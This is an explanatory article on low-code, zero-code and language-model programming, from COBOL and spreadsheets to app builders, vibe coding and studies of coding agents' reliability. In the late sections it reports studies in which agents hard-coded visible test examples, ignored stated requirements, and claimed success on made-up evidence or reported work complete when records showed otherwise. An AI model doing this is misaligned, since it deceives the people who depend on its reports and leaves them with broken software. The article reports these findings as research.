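# Building software with language models in low-code and zero-code development, and who writes software as a result

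## What are low-code, zero-code and language-model programming?

Low-code development means building software mostly by arranging visual components and settings on a screen, with a little hand-written code for what the components can't do. In zero-code development, the builder uses a visual tool or describes the program in plain language, and never writes or edits code. In recent years both have come to overlap with programming by language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can write text and code in response to a request, called a prompt. Someone who wants a booking page for a village hall can now type two sentences and get a working page back, though it may not handle double bookings correctly.

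### Source code and the people who wrote it

A computer's processor carries out machine code, long runs of numbers that stand for very small operations, such as adding two values or copying one to another place in memory. Hardly anyone writes machine code directly. Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python, and another program translates it into operations the machine can perform. For example, the line `total = price * 1.2` adds a 20% tax to a price. The translating program accepts only text that follows the language's grammar exactly, so a missing bracket can stop the code from running. Code with perfect grammar may still compute the wrong thing, because the translator doesn't check whether it does what the programmer intended.

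Learning to do this well takes a long time, and for decades most people had no machine to practise on. Burnett and Scaffidi write in *End-User Development* that before the 1980s, most computing happened on mainframes that professional developers controlled. Everyone else typed simple commands into a terminal, and the departments in charge rarely had the staff to make all the changes people asked for. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), a trade report, also opened with the shortage of analysts and programmers. Much of the effort to let other people program came out of that shortage.

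### English-like languages, fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets

COBOL was an early and very successful attempt. In May 1959 computer users and manufacturers met at the Pentagon to discuss a common language for business programs. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *CODASYL COBOL Journal of Development 1968* (1969), they wanted it in "an English notation and a narrative form", partly because producing many programs quickly often meant taking on "relatively inexperienced programmers". A COBOL instruction therefore looks like `MOVE x TO y`. Jean Sammet, one of the designers, recalled in a history excerpted in XPUB's *Materials* that the group expected novices to use the language and managers to read it. She admitted that they gave little thought to whether it would be easy to learn and never set a readability test.

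COBOL's use of English words removed the smaller part of the difficulty of programming. Ben Shneiderman argued in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985) that working out what a program should do at each step is at least as hard as getting the grammar right. He still credited COBOL with greatly expanding business computing and creating a large community of data-processing programmers. COBOL therefore widened access to programming, but largely by adding professional programmers.

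Fourth-generation languages, which vendors sold widely in the 1980s, let a person state the result they want and leave the system to work out the steps. (Machine code is usually counted as the first generation, assembly language as the second, and languages such as COBOL as the third.) James Martin, the consultant who popularised the term, liked to ask vendors for a program that would give a 6% raise to every engineer with an average job rating of 7 or better. It took about a dozen pages in COBOL and one statement in NOMAD, a fourth-generation language.

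Fisher (1986), in *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages*, judged these languages well suited to budgets, payroll and order entry. Past some "vague level of complexity", he wrote, a lower-level language usually made the job easier, because users could not change the details that the tool hid from them.

It is also unclear how many non-specialists ever used them. EDP Analyzer reported companies whose staff handled their own queries and reports, and even some complete applications. Yet in the seven organisations that *Fourth Generation Languages and End Users* examined, very few end users used the languages directly, and the managers who chose the languages had not considered end users. The difference may be because EDP Analyzer described companies that had bought tools with end users in mind.

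The spreadsheet reached the people the other tools had missed. VisiCalc appeared in 1979, followed by Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel, and cheap personal computers let accountants experiment without asking anybody. A formula such as `=B2*C2` is a tiny program that takes two inputs and computes an output. Burnett and Scaffidi class spreadsheets as programming environments for that reason, though they note that users may not think of themselves as programming.

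### The 55 million estimate

End-user programmers write programs because they want the results, while professionals write them for others to use. The usual estimate of the number of end-user programmers in the United States is 55 million, which the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted in 1995 for the year 2005. In *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) re-examined Boehm's method and found that it relied on undocumented judgement. In *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, which covers the same work, they concluded that his figure actually counted computer users in businesses.

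They then used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to project that 90 million people would use computers in American workplaces in 2012. Of these, over 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases, and over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. The Bureau itself projected fewer than 3 million professional programmers. The new figure for spreadsheet and database users is close to Boehm's older one, so the two are easy to confuse.

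The 55 million included everyone who used a spreadsheet or a database at work, even people who only typed names into a list. The paper called them *potential* end-user programmers, and *End User Software Engineering* kept some of that caution when it repeated the figure, adding that "many" of them wrote formulas and queries. Later accounts often report 55 million end-user developers, which is more than the estimate supports. The 13 million who would call themselves programmers are a better group to compare with professionals, and even they outnumber professionals by more than four to one. All of these figures are forecasts made in 2005.

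### Low-code and zero-code platforms

The analyst firm Forrester Research introduced the term "low-code" in a 2014 report to mean building applications quickly, with minimal hand coding and little up-front spending on setup and training (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Study on Low Code Programming*). The meaning has changed since, but the typical product is easy to recognise. In Microsoft's PowerApps, the builder drags buttons, forms and workflow steps into place. UiPath records a person's mouse movements and keystrokes and generates a program that repeats them. Many platforms also put the finished application online.

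Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants an application for leave requests. She drops a form with two date fields onto a page, connects it to a table of staff, and adds a step that emails the line manager whenever a request comes in. If the line manager approves, another step updates the table. She has written no code, and she can see all the logic on one screen.

*Characteristics and Challenges of Low-Code Development* (2021) analysed practitioners' posts about low-code platforms and found 65 mentions of faster development as a benefit and 52 of ease of learning and use. But some practitioners complained of a steep learning curve, high prices once an application had many users, and complex problems that still needed code. The paper also found six mentions of customisation as a benefit, though other practitioners considered it a weakness.

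Now suppose the clinic allocates leave in the school holidays by rotation, based on who had it in the past three years, with an exception for staff who joined mid-year. There is probably no component for that rule. *The Impacts of Low/No-Code Development on Digital Transformation and Software Development* (2021) explains that the building blocks are ready-made and mostly fixed, so unusual features are slow and awkward to build. The usual solution is custom code, but platforms differ in how much they allow. According to *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023), some make the hand-written code part of the finished application, while others run it inside the platform's own environment. Developers' questions in *Developer Discussion Topics on the Adoption and Barriers of Low Code Software* (2022) show that some platforms let a developer rewrite a single component,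 such as a button, while others offer no way to change the default. Either way, the manager needs a programmer again, at much the same point where Fisher saw fourth-generation languages reach their limits in 1986.

OutSystems, itself a low-code vendor, reported in 2019 that 47% of organisations that had not adopted low-code tools cited lack of knowledge as a reason, 37% cited fear of being locked in to one supplier, and 25% cited security concerns.

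### From code completion to app builders

Limited systems for turning a typed description into a program existed before language models. Burnett and Scaffidi describe one from 2005 that turned English into Python. Its users could not easily predict which sentences it could handle or what program a sentence would produce, and they had to read Python to check the result. Language models have largely removed the limit on which sentences work, but users still cannot easily predict the program they will get and still have to read code to check it.

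The first widely used form of language-model programming was code completion. GitHub released Copilot in 2021 as a plugin for code editors, and according to Qaswa's *I've got some vibsplaining to do*, it appealed to programmers because it anticipated what they were about to type. The programmer writes a comment or the start of a line, the model proposes what comes next, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. Code completion helps only people who already write code.

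Chat came next, with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A person describes what they want, copies the code from the reply into a file, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. Someone with no training can do this if they can find out where to put the file and how to run it.

Liu and colleagues compared visual low-code tools with language models, using questions that developers posted on Stack Overflow between June 2020 and September 2023. After sorting the questions by hand, they had 411 about visual tools and 595 about language models. People used language models for a wider range of programs, whereas many of the questions about visual tools concerned web development. Language-model users also needed more technical knowledge and had more trouble with reliability. Stack Overflow draws mostly people who program, so the study tells us little about complete beginners, and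 its data don't cover later tools.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. The person no longer has to copy code and error messages back and forth. To add the clinic's rotation rule, an agent would find the relevant file, change it, run the tests, and try again if one failed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reposted in Willison, 2026). This is one expert's impression, and he attached "a number of asterisks" to it. If he is roughly right, experiments with agents from 2025 or earlier tested a much weaker tool.

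App builders such as Lovable and Replit provide an agent through a web page. The user types a description, the service has a model write the code and sets up the database and hosting, and the user gets a running web application. The user can then make changes with further prompts. This is zero-code development without the fixed components, so the clinic manager can ask for her rotation rule, but she can no longer see the logic. Liu and colleagues describe visual tools as readable and unambiguous, whereas a generated program may be based on a misreading of the prompt. A manager who cannot read code can find that out only by trying the application.

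### Vibe coding

Karpathy coined the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X in early February 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025) for a kind of coding in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to Composer, the agent in the code editor Cursor, and accepted every change without reading the diffs, the lists of altered lines that programmers normally review. When an error message appeared, he pasted it in without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug went away. He thought this was fine for "throwaway weekend projects".

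Strictly, vibe coding means having a language model write the code and judging the result only by how the program behaves. Martin Fowler uses the term this way in *Vibe Coding* and recommends the practice for disposable software with a limited audience. The term applies regardless of programming skill. Karpathy and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, are both expert programmers, and Torvalds used the method for a visualisation tool in a hobby project because he knew little Python.

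Within weeks of the phrase "vibe coding" appearing, Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying it to all code written with AI help. Merriam-Webster's entry of March 2025 falls somewhere between that loose usage and the original definition. It describes telling an AI program what you want and letting it make the product, with no need to understand how the code works. The loosest sense includes both an engineer who reviews every line the AI writes and an accountant who has never seen a line of code. Any count of vibe coders therefore depends heavily on which sense is used.

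Because a person can vibe code by chat, with an agent or in an app builder, it has its own row in the table.

| Way of working | Who writes the code | Who reads it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional programming | Programmer | Programmer, often a colleague too | Programmer, then the users |
| Spreadsheet | User, as formulas | User, if anyone | User |
| Low-code platform | Platform, plus a little by hand | Builder, for the hand-written part | Platform |
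| Visual zero-code platform | Platform | Nobody; the builder sees the components | Platform |
| Code completion | Programmer and model together | Programmer | Programmer |
| Chat | Model | The person who copies it, as far as they can | The same person |
| Coding agent | Model | Programmer, in whole or in part | Agent while it works, then the person |
| App builder | Model | Often nobody | The builder's hosting service |
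| Vibe coding | Model | Nobody, by definition | The person, an agent or a hosting service |

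## How does a plain-language or pseudocode description become a program?

A person types a request, a language model writes code, and a computer runs it. The person looks at the result and asks for a change, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the staff of an office share one van and book it in a paper diary. The manager, who has never programmed, opens an app builder and types "Make a page where staff can book the van."

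### From one sentence to a running page

Her colleagues would understand that sentence, because they already know how the office uses the van. As a description of a program it leaves a good deal open:

- Can two bookings overlap? Can one start at the moment another ends?
- Who may cancel a booking: the person who made it, the manager, anyone?
- Who may see the bookings, and can they also see where a colleague is driving?
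- Who counts as staff, and how does the page recognise them?

The finished program will behave in some definite way on each of these points, whether or not anybody thought about them. If the code doesn't check for overlaps, for example, the page will accept overlapping bookings.

The model receives much more text than the manager's sentence. The app builder adds standing instructions, such as which programming language and database to use, along with any existing project files and the conversation so far. Pattnayak and Bohra (2025), in *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development*, explain that chat-based builders use the conversation as their memory. Bolt.new, which builds web applications through chat, draws on the log of the user's instructions and of the code it wrote earlier. Some platforms may also repeat the project's requirements to the model after each reply.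 If the manager mentions on Monday that only she may cancel other people's bookings, that remark has to reach the model on Friday, when it rewrites the cancel button. Coding agents can also miss information in large programs, because they read only some of the files and can't take account of a rule in a file they haven't opened.

A language model writes code as it writes any other text, one short fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. If the request leaves out a detail, the model tends to fill it in with something common in similar programs. Rao, Tsay and colleagues describe this problem in *AI for Low-Code for AI* (2023), a paper on LowCoder, which turned typed requests into visual blocks for machine-learning tasks. Users often named only some of the settings an operation needed, and when the team had a model write out the whole instruction, it often made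 up arbitrary values. LowCoder instead filled in the settings that the request mentioned and could highlight others for the user to consider. An app builder does much the same if it asks the manager which people may cancel.

Many tools have the model write a short plan before any code. For the van, the plan might list a table of bookings (driver, start, end), a calendar page, a form and a cancel button. The manager can read all of this and fix a mistake at this stage by editing one sentence. Then the model writes the files. Bolt.new produces both the page users see and the server code behind it, and runs them in a container, a sealed-off space on a computer. It shows the code as it writes it and can put the finished site online through a hosting service.

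The first run may well fail. For example, the page's code might request a column named `start_time` from the database when the model earlier named that column `start`. The database returns an error message naming the missing column, the tool adds the message to the model's input, and the model corrects the line. An agent goes through several rounds of this before the person sees anything. Error messages are good feedback because they are specific and immediate. But a computer produces one only when it cannot carry out an instruction, so a page that accepts two bookings for the same hour produces no error.

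So the manager has to check the program herself. LowCoder showed users a table of their data before and after processing and reran the program whenever they changed a block, so they saw the effect of each change immediately. The preview in an app builder lets the manager check the van page in a similar way. She books the van from 9 to 11, then from 10 to 12, and sees both overlapping bookings on the calendar.

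When a user types "no double bookings", the model changes the code, and any such change can damage parts that already worked. *Componentization* (Lingo, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a person who wants to alter one function in generated code. If she asks the model again, the new version may break the tests or parts she didn't mention. If she copies the code out and edits it by hand, she loses the connection to the conversation. Lingo and colleagues split the model's output into pieces that the user can edit or regenerate one at a time. Only four people tried this approach, so there is little evidence that it works. Today's coding agents usually edit particular lines and leave the rest of the file alone, which helps, but a changed line can still break code elsewhere that depends on it.

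### Writing the overlap rule in pseudocode

"No double bookings" is clearer than the original request. It still doesn't settle whether one colleague can take the van at eleven if another brings it back at eleven. Writing the rule in pseudocode makes the manager decide:

```
when someone asks for the van from NEW START to NEW END:
    look at each existing booking
    if NEW START is before that booking ends
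       and NEW END is after that booking starts:
           refuse the request
    if no existing booking led to a refusal:
           save the new booking
```

Suppose the van already has a booking from 9 to 11. A request for 10–12 starts before 11 and ends after 9, so both conditions hold and the page refuses it. A request for 11–12 also ends after 9, but it doesn't start before 11, so the page accepts it. If the office wants half an hour for refuelling between drivers, the manager can see which line to change.

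Another rule sounds just as sensible: refuse any request that starts during an existing booking. The table compares the two, with 9–11 already taken.

| Request | Rule above: starts before 11 and ends after 9 | Simpler rule: starts during 9–11 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 11–12 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 8–12 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

The simpler rule lets somebody book the van from 8 to 12 even when a colleague has already booked part of that time. A manager who tested only 10–12 and 11–12 would conclude that the rule worked.

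The model can still make mistakes when it translates the pseudocode. If it writes "before or at the same time as" where she wrote "before", the page will reject the handover at eleven. But the pseudocode leaves the model far less to decide and gives her something definite to check the page against.

### Dijkstra's objection, and the reply to it

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought programming in ordinary language was a bad idea. In *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"* (1978), he argued that formal notation is useful because it has a few simple rules, and following them prevents many kinds of nonsense that people produce in ordinary language without noticing. He pointed to mathematics, which in his account stagnated while people did algebra in words and flourished once Vieta, Descartes and others gave it symbols. He also doubted that ordinary language would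 save much work, because even if a machine could accept it, users would still have to work out exactly what they meant, without notation to help them.

The van example partly supports Dijkstra, since "no double bookings" sounds like a complete instruction but isn't. However, Dijkstra had in mind a machine that takes its instructions in English, whereas a language model writes source code. That code is a formal text containing a definite answer to every question the manager left open, but she can't read it.

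The usual reply to Dijkstra is that nobody needs to get the description right the first time. The manager sees the page, notices that any colleague can delete her booking, and says so. People often find out what they want by seeing a version that isn't right, and with a language model each attempt takes little effort. LowCoder's 20 test users worked roughly like this. With the typed-request feature, they built a working program in 85% of their tasks and went on to improve it in 72.5%. The feature was less helpful to novices who were unclear about their goals. Unlike the van page, each LowCoder program also had a score, usually its accuracy on test data, so users could see whether a change had helped.

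Correcting what you see on the screen also doesn't fix behaviour that never appears there. Suppose two colleagues, Amira and Joe, both press "Book" for 10–12 at the same instant. The program compares Amira's request with the list and finds the van free. Before saving her booking, it compares Joe's request with the same list and finds the van free again. It then saves both, so the van is booked twice, even though the overlap rule is correct and the program applied it to each request. The manager could test the page alone for hours without seeing this happen. The remedy is to have the database check and save in a single step that no other request can interrupt, but somebody has to know to ask for it.

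The same goes for who may see the bookings. The page might hide colleagues' destinations while the server still sends them to every browser, where anyone who looks can find them.

### Three ways to narrow the gap

One approach is to let the user edit the plan directly. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Low-code LLM*, put a flowchart between the request and the result. The user types a brief description of the task. A planning model, under instructions to lay out a procedure and leave the task itself alone, then writes a list of steps in a fixed format. Each step has a name, a description and, where needed, a jump such as "if the van is not free, go back to step 2". Because the format is fixed, the software can draw the steps as a flowchart, and the user can make six kinds of edit by clicking, dragging or typing:

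- add or remove a step
- change a step's name or description
- add or remove a jump
- change the order of the steps
- expand a step into a smaller flowchart of its own
- ask for a new plan, or confirm the one on the screen

Once the user confirms, the software turns the flowchart back into text and gives it to an executing model, with instructions to follow it strictly.

For the van, the planning model might draw an arrow straight from "choose times" to "save booking". The manager would probably notice that nothing checks whether the van is free. She could add that step, with a jump back to "choose times" if the van is taken. She could also expand the new step and enter her overlap rule. If she doesn't, "check that the van is free" is as vague as her original request, and the executing model has to interpret it. Liu and colleagues explain that when people use the tool for programming, the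 model generates the code from a natural-language description of the whole workflow. The flowchart therefore fixes the order of the steps and the branches between them, but the model still interprets the wording of each step.

The executing model has only its instructions to keep it to the plan, but Cai and colleagues report that it followed the plan in four trial cases. These were an essay, a hotel's virtual assistant, a helper for writing CVs, and a programming task in which the generated code followed an expert's design for a larger system. They used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and did not compare their flowchart users with people working by ordinary chat. They also acknowledge that users have to understand the flowchart before they can change it, that a bad plan needs a lot of editing, and that the method assumes users know the subject well enough to correct the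 plan.

In *"What It Wants Me To Say"* (2023), Michael Xieyang Liu, Advait Sarkar and colleagues described a system that explained code after a model had written it. The system had a model turn a question about a spreadsheet into Python, ran the Python, and translated the code back into plain-language steps that the user could edit. In an experiment with 24 people, those who saw the steps understood what the system could do, and how to phrase a request, better than those who got general advice on phrasing.

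The steps describe the code that the model wrote, which may differ from what the user asked for. The van manager might read "refuse a booking if it starts during another booking" and realize that this would let a colleague book the van from 8 to 12 even if another booking starts within those hours. Catching such an error depends on the steps describing the code faithfully, and on the code being short enough for someone to read its description. A spreadsheet question may need only a few steps, but a complete booking page needs many more, most of them unrelated to bookings.

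The third approach is to decide what the program must do before the model writes any of it. The person writes a specification, or edits one that the model drafts, and adds examples with the right answers. A programmer then turns the examples into tests, or has the model do it. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare its answer with the expected one. For the van, the three requests in the table would make three tests. An agent can run the tests after every change, including changes that have nothing to do with overlaps. The examples have to come from a person who knows the answers, because if the model writes both the tests and the code from the same misreading of "no double bookings", the wrong code will pass.

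Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents a written requirement for a program, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, and marked the result out of 100 on cases the agent had not seen. In one experiment, they varied the number of worked examples the agent could test its program against. With no examples, all three attempts at the PDF translator scored zero. With two, the average was 34.3. On a second task, turning documents into slides, the average rose from 4.2 to 33.5. Four examples did no better than two on the PDF task, and on the slides task the average fell to 15.2, though with three attempts per condition the fall may be chance.

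In a related experiment, the researchers told the agent in advance which components to build and how to connect them. The PDF scores barely changed, but the slides average fell from 29.6 to 7.4. When they instead asked the agent to write extra test cases and run its program from start to finish, the PDF average rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the variation between runs. The samples are small, but the results suggest that someone with limited time should spend it on examples of correct behaviour and leave the program's internal design to the agent.

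### How reliable the process is in late 2026

When somebody writes everything down, current models do very well. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, gives an example from another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, that runs at least 5,000 times faster. The prompt even specifies how the program should treat the number 1 and the value `True`. Hardly anyone writes requests that detailed at work. In Cognition's experience with Devin, models still struggle to work out what the user intended and to respect unstated constraints, so people have to step in.

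FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version of the benchmark, the grading uses tests the agent never sees and a list of criteria from the maintainer. These cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, and the project's own conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* also lists the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the agent stayed within the scope of the task. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

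On version 2.0, released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. On version 1.1, they had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 44.2%. The tasks in version 2.0 are harder, with a typical reference solution changing 89% more lines of code and 43% more essential criteria to meet. The scores are average marks, so they don't directly measure how often a maintainer would accept the work. But since a failed solution counts as zero, Opus 5.5 must have met the essential criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts, assuming no solution can earn more than full marks.

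The standard is also higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and when Cognition checked the original changes, it often found mistakes in unusual cases. It also found a security hole in one project's existing code.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning things nobody asked for explicitly but an agent could infer from the request and the code. A request might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a neighbouring one. The van page could easily have this fault if the model adds the overlap rule to the form for new bookings but not to the form for changing them. A driver could then book 7 to 8 and move the booking to 10 to 12, and the page would accept the change even if it overlaps another booking.

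Agents did much worse in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, published in October 2026. Its 25 tasks involve either building a new agent, meaning a program that uses a language model and some tools to do one recurring job, or adding to or improving an existing one. These tasks are much harder than building a booking page, and the five models tested did not include the strongest ones on FrontierCode. On the ten tasks that started from an empty folder, the best model averaged 19.1 out of 100, and 20 of the 50 attempts scored zero. On the ten that added features to existing software, the best average was 31.6.

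The program often worked on the two examples per task that the agent could see and failed on the six that the markers held back. In eleven attempts at building a new agent, the program scored 90 or more on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of these attempts, the agent had written the two visible examples into the code. The faulty overlap rule, which gets 10–12 and 11–12 right, is a small version of the same failure. The requirement had stated what the hidden examples tested, so the agents had the information they needed.

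Wang and colleagues also had a language model review the source code of the finished programs without running them. Excluding the weakest of the five models, programs that scored zero when run averaged 44.2 for their code and the others averaged 45.8, so the review scores hardly distinguished working programs from broken ones. Results also varied widely between attempts. On one task, three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol under identical conditions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Someone who asks twice for the van page may get two quite different programs.

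*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines where long runs go wrong, using 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 tasks that the agents carried out by typing commands. No combination of model and tool passed more than 45% of the tasks. That failure rate is out of date because the agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the pattern of failure is still informative. Half of the 1,184 failed runs had made the deciding mistake by step 7, yet the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, in runs that lasted a median of 27 steps. In one, the agent had to build a website inside a particular folder. Its command to enter the folder failed without any message, so it built the whole site in the wrong place. It learned of the mistake at step 23, when another command reported an error.

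The deciding mistake was an unchecked assumption in 30.7% of the failed runs, a lack of knowledge in 24.0%, and ignoring an explicit requirement of the task in 14.9%. The agent also made and recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of the successful runs. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

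Written requirements also made failures easier to catch. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read runs in progress and flag those that could no longer succeed. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the name of the task and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Among runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%.

An agent's message that it has finished is weak evidence that the program works. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually after the run was beyond recovery. Agents built on newer models still do something similar, though perhaps less often. Wang and colleagues compared 61 of their agents' final reports with the records of the work and found nine that claimed the work was complete when the records showed otherwise. The records did not contradict any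 of the reports that admitted partial failure in this way. If the app builder reports that the van page now prevents double bookings, the manager should still test it by trying to book 8 to 12.

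## How is the work divided between the person and the model?

In the van example, the manager decided that bookings must not overlap, and the model decided how the program would check. The largest study of whether real work divides this way is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, the coding agent it studied. The study covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people exchanged messages with the agent between October 2025 and April 2026. It leaves out automated runs and sessions inside other companies' code editors.

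### Planning and execution

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions in it and sorted them into planning and execution. No researcher read the transcripts. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave two figures for each session, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

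On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. "Only the manager may cancel someone else's booking" would count as planning, and storing the start time in a column called `start` would count as execution. Other decisions are harder to classify. Suppose the model lets one driver take the van at the moment another returns it, and never mentions this. That is a decision about how the office works, but it appears only as a symbol in the code. A model listing decisions from a transcript could easily miss it, so people's real share of the planning may be below 70%.

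A typical session had about four turns, each made up of one prompt and everything the agent did before the next. The agent took about ten actions per turn, such as reading a file or running a command, and produced about 2,400 words. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also classified each session by its main purpose. Over the whole period, people were fixing something broken in 26% of sessions, building something new in 25%, and operating software, which includes putting it online and monitoring it, in 17%. The share spent on fixing fell from 33% in October to 19% in April, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data together rose from about 10% to 20%. Better models probably explain some of the fall in fixing, since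 an agent that tests its own work leaves fewer bugs for a separate session. But the users also changed over those months, with managers, salespeople and lawyers the fastest-growing groups outside software, and they may have brought different work.

### Expertise and success

Claude also rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user framed instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case the script gets wrong at month-end.

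In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Much of that gap reflects who the experts are and what they work on. When Anthropic controlled for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over all four steps, that is roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output.

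More output is not a benefit in itself, so Anthropic also measured success. Because it could not ask users whether they got what they wanted, it had a model read each transcript and judge whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Anthropic calls a session a *verified success* if the model judged it successful and the transcript also contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a matching commit (a saved set of changes to a program's code) or pull request (a proposed set of changes for others to review). The figures below compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject.

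| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success is a strict measure, because someone who asks how a program works may get a correct answer without producing a test or commit. A rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the other 70% failed. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, and expertise beyond that adds only a little more.

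Anthropic counts a session as troubled if it includes an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. It counts a troubled session as abandoned if the session failed outright and Claude wrote no code. This measure misses people who gave up after Claude had written some code, and it includes people who came back the next day and succeeded in a new session.

Occupation mattered less to success than expertise did. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers scored slightly above it. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which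 counts as evidence of success.

### How far to trust the Anthropic figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that people in any occupation can use it. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

The more serious problem is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, because the rating takes account of what people ask Claude to verify. If the tests pass, they also turn a success into a verified one. Similarly, a user whose session goes badly because the model is weak at the task may look confused. Some link between expertise and success would therefore appear even if expertise made no difference. Anthropic checked its labels against automatic records and found that over 90% of the sessions the model labelled as writing or changing code did change code.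 That check does not test whether the expertise rating is independent of the outcome.

The scale also mixes domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem the software is for, with knowledge of programming. Anthropic's example of an expert request shows deep familiarity with the code and its technical environment, so experts doing better does not establish that knowing accounting can replace knowing Python. The comparison of occupations is better evidence on that point, but it sorts people by job, so a biologist who has programmed for ten years counts as someone from outside software. In addition, the model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

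Everyone in the data had chosen to use a coding agent, so people who never tried one are missing, and those who tried once and left are probably under-represented. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not observe whether the code was useful afterwards. The small gap between occupations is believable for people already comfortable with such tools, but it is weak evidence about everyone else.

### How often people step in

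*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset from independent researchers that others can inspect. It contains sessions from programmers who installed Entire, a tool that logs their conversations with an agent and links them to the resulting commits. The dataset was first released in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

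The links to commits show how much of the agents' code people kept. About 59% of it ended up in a commit, and people deleted most of the rest. In the April release, the figure was 44%. Agents have improved since then, but the number of projects has also more than tripled, so the two figures describe different groups of people. A commit doesn't prove that anyone later used the program.

Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote 55% of the committed lines on average, but few sessions were close to that average. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. In 25% the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The researchers call these sessions vibe coding, although they measured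 who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it.

Sessions of this kind cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and agent shared the writing. An automatic scanner also flagged 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.15 for shared writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. A third of all the weaknesses concerned a single setting in the scripts that automate a project's builds, so the count doesn't measure how dangerous the code was.

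In the Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% more, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. In total, they stepped in on about half of all turns, and nearly as often when the agent was writing all the code. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported in an earlier study.

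People are especially likely to interrupt an agent when it has just finished its plan and is about to carry it out. Finishing the plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, but it makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions overall. This fits Anthropic's division of labour between planning and execution. But the most common type of user in the collection, the "expert nitpicker", also steers execution, keeping the same goal throughout and sending precise corrections about how to reach it.

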